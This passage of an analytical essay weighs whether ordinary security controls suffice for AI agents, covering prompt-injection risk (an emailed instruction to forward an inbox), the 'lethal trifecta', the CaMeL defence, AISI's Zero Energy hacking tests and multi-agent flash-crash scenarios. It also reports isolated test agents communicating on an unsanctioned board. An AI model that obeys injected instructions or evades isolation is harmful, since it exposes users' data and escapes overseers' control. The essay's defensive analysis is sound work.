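Agents may also affect each other in unforeseen ways that no policy covers. Venables called the problem "conceptually similar" to managing people, but he expected agents' interactions to produce behaviour that companies would have to watch for separately. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI test had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

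Specialists differ on how much to expect of human approval as a safeguard for agents' actions. ICAEW, the accountancy body, discusses a test incident that the UK's AI Security Institute investigated, and says human vigilance matters more than technical barriers where agents are more capable. The forum is more doubtful, noting that agents working in parallel produce too much for anyone to review item by item, and that people who click through approvals may create only the illusion of oversight. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 2,000 actions would take almost 17 hours. If only 20 were irreversible, reviewing those would take ten minutes. Limiting review to irreversible actions is a better use of a reviewer's time and fits Venables' preference for having the system enforce routine limits.

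Some of the forum's remedies adapt old ideas. The forum discusses the "lethal trifecta", a practitioners' name for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An email assistant has all three, so a stranger could email it instructions to forward the inbox. The company can remove one of them, for example by letting the assistant write only to approved addresses. Banks follow similar reasoning when they stop the same employee from adding a new supplier and then paying it. But a sales team would have little use for an assistant that couldn't write to new customers.

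Another remedy, a design called CaMeL, converts the user's request into a small program. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about its use. An incoming email could supply the date of a meeting but couldn't add a step that forwards the inbox. A false date would still get through. Web frameworks prevent SQL injection in a similar way, but a company can't get this protection by applying its existing controls more carefully, because the agent itself has to be built this way.

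Venables and the forum are closer than the forum's opening claim suggests. The forum says that existing standards remain relevant to infrastructure, and that conventional controls suit the environment an agent runs in and the tools it can reach. In its view, the new failures occur in the model and the harness, the software that manages the model's prompts, memory and use of tools. Venables also wants the firmest controls outside the model.

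Incidents so far mostly support Venables's view. In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In the incident ICAEW describes, the testers hadn't restricted the agents' access to the open internet. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with advice that a security team would recognise: limited access, sandboxing, monitoring, active human oversight and a way to shut agents down (MLex, *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning*, 2026).

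These were tests, though, and a company's own agents will mostly fail in more mundane ways. A better answer would come from investigating many incidents at ordinary companies and checking whether each agent had more access than its job required. If most did, the companies needed to apply familiar security practices better. The forum would have the stronger case if agents often caused serious harm with permissions that had looked right beforehand.

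### Do basic controls hold against attackers who use AI?

Venables worries more about the scale of attacks than about newly discovered vulnerabilities, because companies with weak security can no longer count on attackers being too busy to target them. With AI, attackers can keep returning to a company that resisted the first attempt and automate turning a break-in into money.

This is why he wants companies to apply basic controls much more consistently. If a company has 2,000 systems and 20 of them have a serious configuration mistake, an attacker with time to try 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one mistake. Reducing the number of systems with mistakes to two lowers that chance to about 5%, but an attacker who can try all 2,000 will find a mistake in either case.

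So consistency alone can't keep out a sufficiently persistent attacker unless it is perfect, which it never is. It still helps, because the attacker has to make more attempts, which gives the company more chances to notice. Network segmentation, which Venables also recommends, matters more here than the odds of a mistake, because it divides a network so that someone who breaks into one system can't easily reach the others.

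The NCSC's account of recent attacks is largely consistent with his view. In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, attacks had risen too. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers were using software written for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. CyberScoop's report of the same announcement says the agency believes good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

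The agency can only describe attacks that somebody detected, and attackers who use unknown flaws are harder to detect. Its finding also concerns the tools that ordinary criminals had in autumn 2026, and the best models can do much more.

A week later, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger security controls than an earlier, weakly defended one, and that its designers hadn't planted a way in. Two OpenAI models still compromised it without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

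This is the most serious evidence against relying on the basics, but the attack was easier than it would be at a real company. AISI had turned off the safeguards that restrict the models' use for hacking, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network either, whereas a real security team might have noticed the attack and stopped it.

Companies should take the least reassurance from the missing safeguards. Venables had already said that anyone relying on restrictions in advanced models would "be disappointed", because weaker and more open models gain the same abilities over time. He pointed out that lower-end models could also find many of the vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic's Mythos. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was also discouraging, because at $168 it is cheap to try the same thing on many companies.

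The NCSC said that progress of this kind "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its practical advice was still conventional. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises it as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. Patching is a basic security practice, but many companies can't do it within hours because they first test each patch in case it breaks something. A company like Venables' former employer, where one encryption upgrade took 18 months, would have to reorganise how it makes changes to follow this advice.

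Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers have the advantage because organising a response is difficult. He cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker can run an agent freely and accept that it will often fail, but a defender whose agent shuts down the payroll system has to explain it to the finance director. Venables, who invests in AI tools for small security teams, is more hopeful about defenders.

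Venables and the NCSC agree that many organisations have neglected the basics. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now find. That history makes Venables' remedy look harder, since companies have been hearing the same advice for decades.

Growth in software will make consistency even harder. Venables predicts that models will eventually write code with fewer vulnerabilities per line, but that companies will produce far more of it. A company with three times as much code and half as many vulnerabilities per line would have 50% more vulnerabilities in total.

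Venables bases his advice to repair the foundations first partly on 2025 research by Google's DORA team. *From adoption to impact*, the team's own account reposted on sechub.in, says that the researchers used cluster analysis, which sorts people or teams into groups with similar characteristics, on data from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. About 90% of developers used AI in their daily work, but their teams' performance varied considerably. The researchers concluded that AI acts as an amplifier, and Venables draws on this conclusion. The companion guide, *DORA AI Capabilities Model* (Abbas, DeBellis and colleagues, 2025), also draws on interviews with developers and, according to DORA, covers seven capabilities that increase the benefits of AI.

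The finding is plausible, but grouping teams this way can't establish that AI widened the gap between them. Disciplined teams probably outperformed the others before they had AI. With 90% of developers already using it, few non-users remain for comparison, so researchers would need to follow the same teams before and after they adopted it. The study is about producing software and provides little evidence about whether a well-run company can withstand an attack.

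AISI could test that more directly by rerunning Zero Energy with defenders present and the setup error corrected, then removing one control at a time to see which removals made the attack faster or cheaper. If the models still succeeded every time against an alert team with every basic control in place, Venables' advice would need additions.

### Can one organisation manage second-order risks?

Venables writes about a different limit in his blog post *Where the Wild Things Are*, which discusses second-order risks. These can appear even when every system works as its owner intended. The table gives the risks he lists and adds invented examples and an assessment of what a single company could do about each.

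| Risk | Example | What one company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstandings between people who rely on AI | Two firms sign a contract after reading AI summaries that differ on who pays for delays | Have its own lawyer read the contract |
| Complex interactions between agents | A seller's pricing agent and a buyer's purchasing agent keep reacting to each other | Limit its own agent |
| Deskilling | Claims staff approve a model's decisions for years and can't do the work when it fails | Make staff practise without the model |
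| Programming interfaces for everything | Customers deal only with agents, and an unusual complaint reaches nobody | Keep a way to speak to a person |
| Augmented reality | Smart glasses cover a product's label with an advertisement | Very little, unless it supplies the glasses |
| AI replacing a person under dual control | An agent approves payments that another agent prepared | Keep a person or an independent check in one role |

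Dual control requires two people to approve an action, such as a large bank transfer, so that neither can put through a mistaken or fraudulent one alone. If each misses one bad payment in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 10,000. Two agents with the same error rate that run on the same model and always make the same mistakes will both miss one in 100, so the second approval adds nothing. Keeping one person helps only if that person checks the payment instead of simply accepting the agent's recommendation.

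A company's existing risk process can deal with this, because the company decides who approves its payments. But it may never make that decision openly. One department might automate preparing payments and another might automate approving them a year later, with each change looking like a sensible saving.

Interactions between companies are harder. On the Alice podcast, Venables said he thought the first "agentic flash crash" was "very close". In his scenario, a website posts a wrong price and a billion agents rush to buy. The name comes from sudden market collapses such as the one in May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes.

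A shop might mistakenly list a £900 laptop at £90. Each shopper's agent has permission to spend up to £100 on a good offer, so each purchase is within its limits. The shop could protect itself by capping orders per minute or blocking any price far below cost. But rival shops' pricing agents may already have matched the £90, and other agents may have bought laptops to resell. The first shop could then correct its own price but couldn't stop the repricing and reselling elsewhere.

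This is awkward for enterprise risk management, which needs an owner and a limit for each risk. The shop's managers can own the risk of a wrong price, but nobody owns the risk created by the crowd of buyers, and a sensible limit on each agent doesn't limit what the agents do together. Stock exchanges can pause trading when prices move too far. Nobody has the same power over all online shops, so preventing this kind of crash would need cooperation between companies, or a regulator.

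The shop can still plan for the crash as it would for a flood. It can't prevent the crash, but it can work out how much it might lose, write terms that let it cancel mistaken orders, and practise shutting down its sales system. To that extent, the risk fits the process Venables recommends.

It is hard to estimate the loss from an event nobody has seen before, and a company's risk register can only contain risks that someone has thought of. Venables compares AI to the smartphone, whose risks people discussed at length in the late 2000s without foreseeing those that came with social media and gig work.

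His concerns therefore qualify the central claim, though he doesn't put it that way. He told Alice's listeners to keep to first principles "and everything will be fine". Minutes later, he said of billions of competing agents, "Who knows what risks will emerge from that". The two remarks are compatible if the reassurance covers only what a company does with its own systems. It would be a mistake to apply it to the economy those systems trade in.

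Simulation could reduce this uncertainty. The podcast's host described environments in which agents carry out business tasks while researchers watch for bad behaviour before deployment. Researchers could put agents from several companies in such an environment, give each company sensible controls, and introduce a wrong price. If large losses followed even though every control worked, companies would know that managing their own agents wasn't enough. An absence of large losses would be harder to interpret, because real agents might develop habits that the simulated ones lacked.
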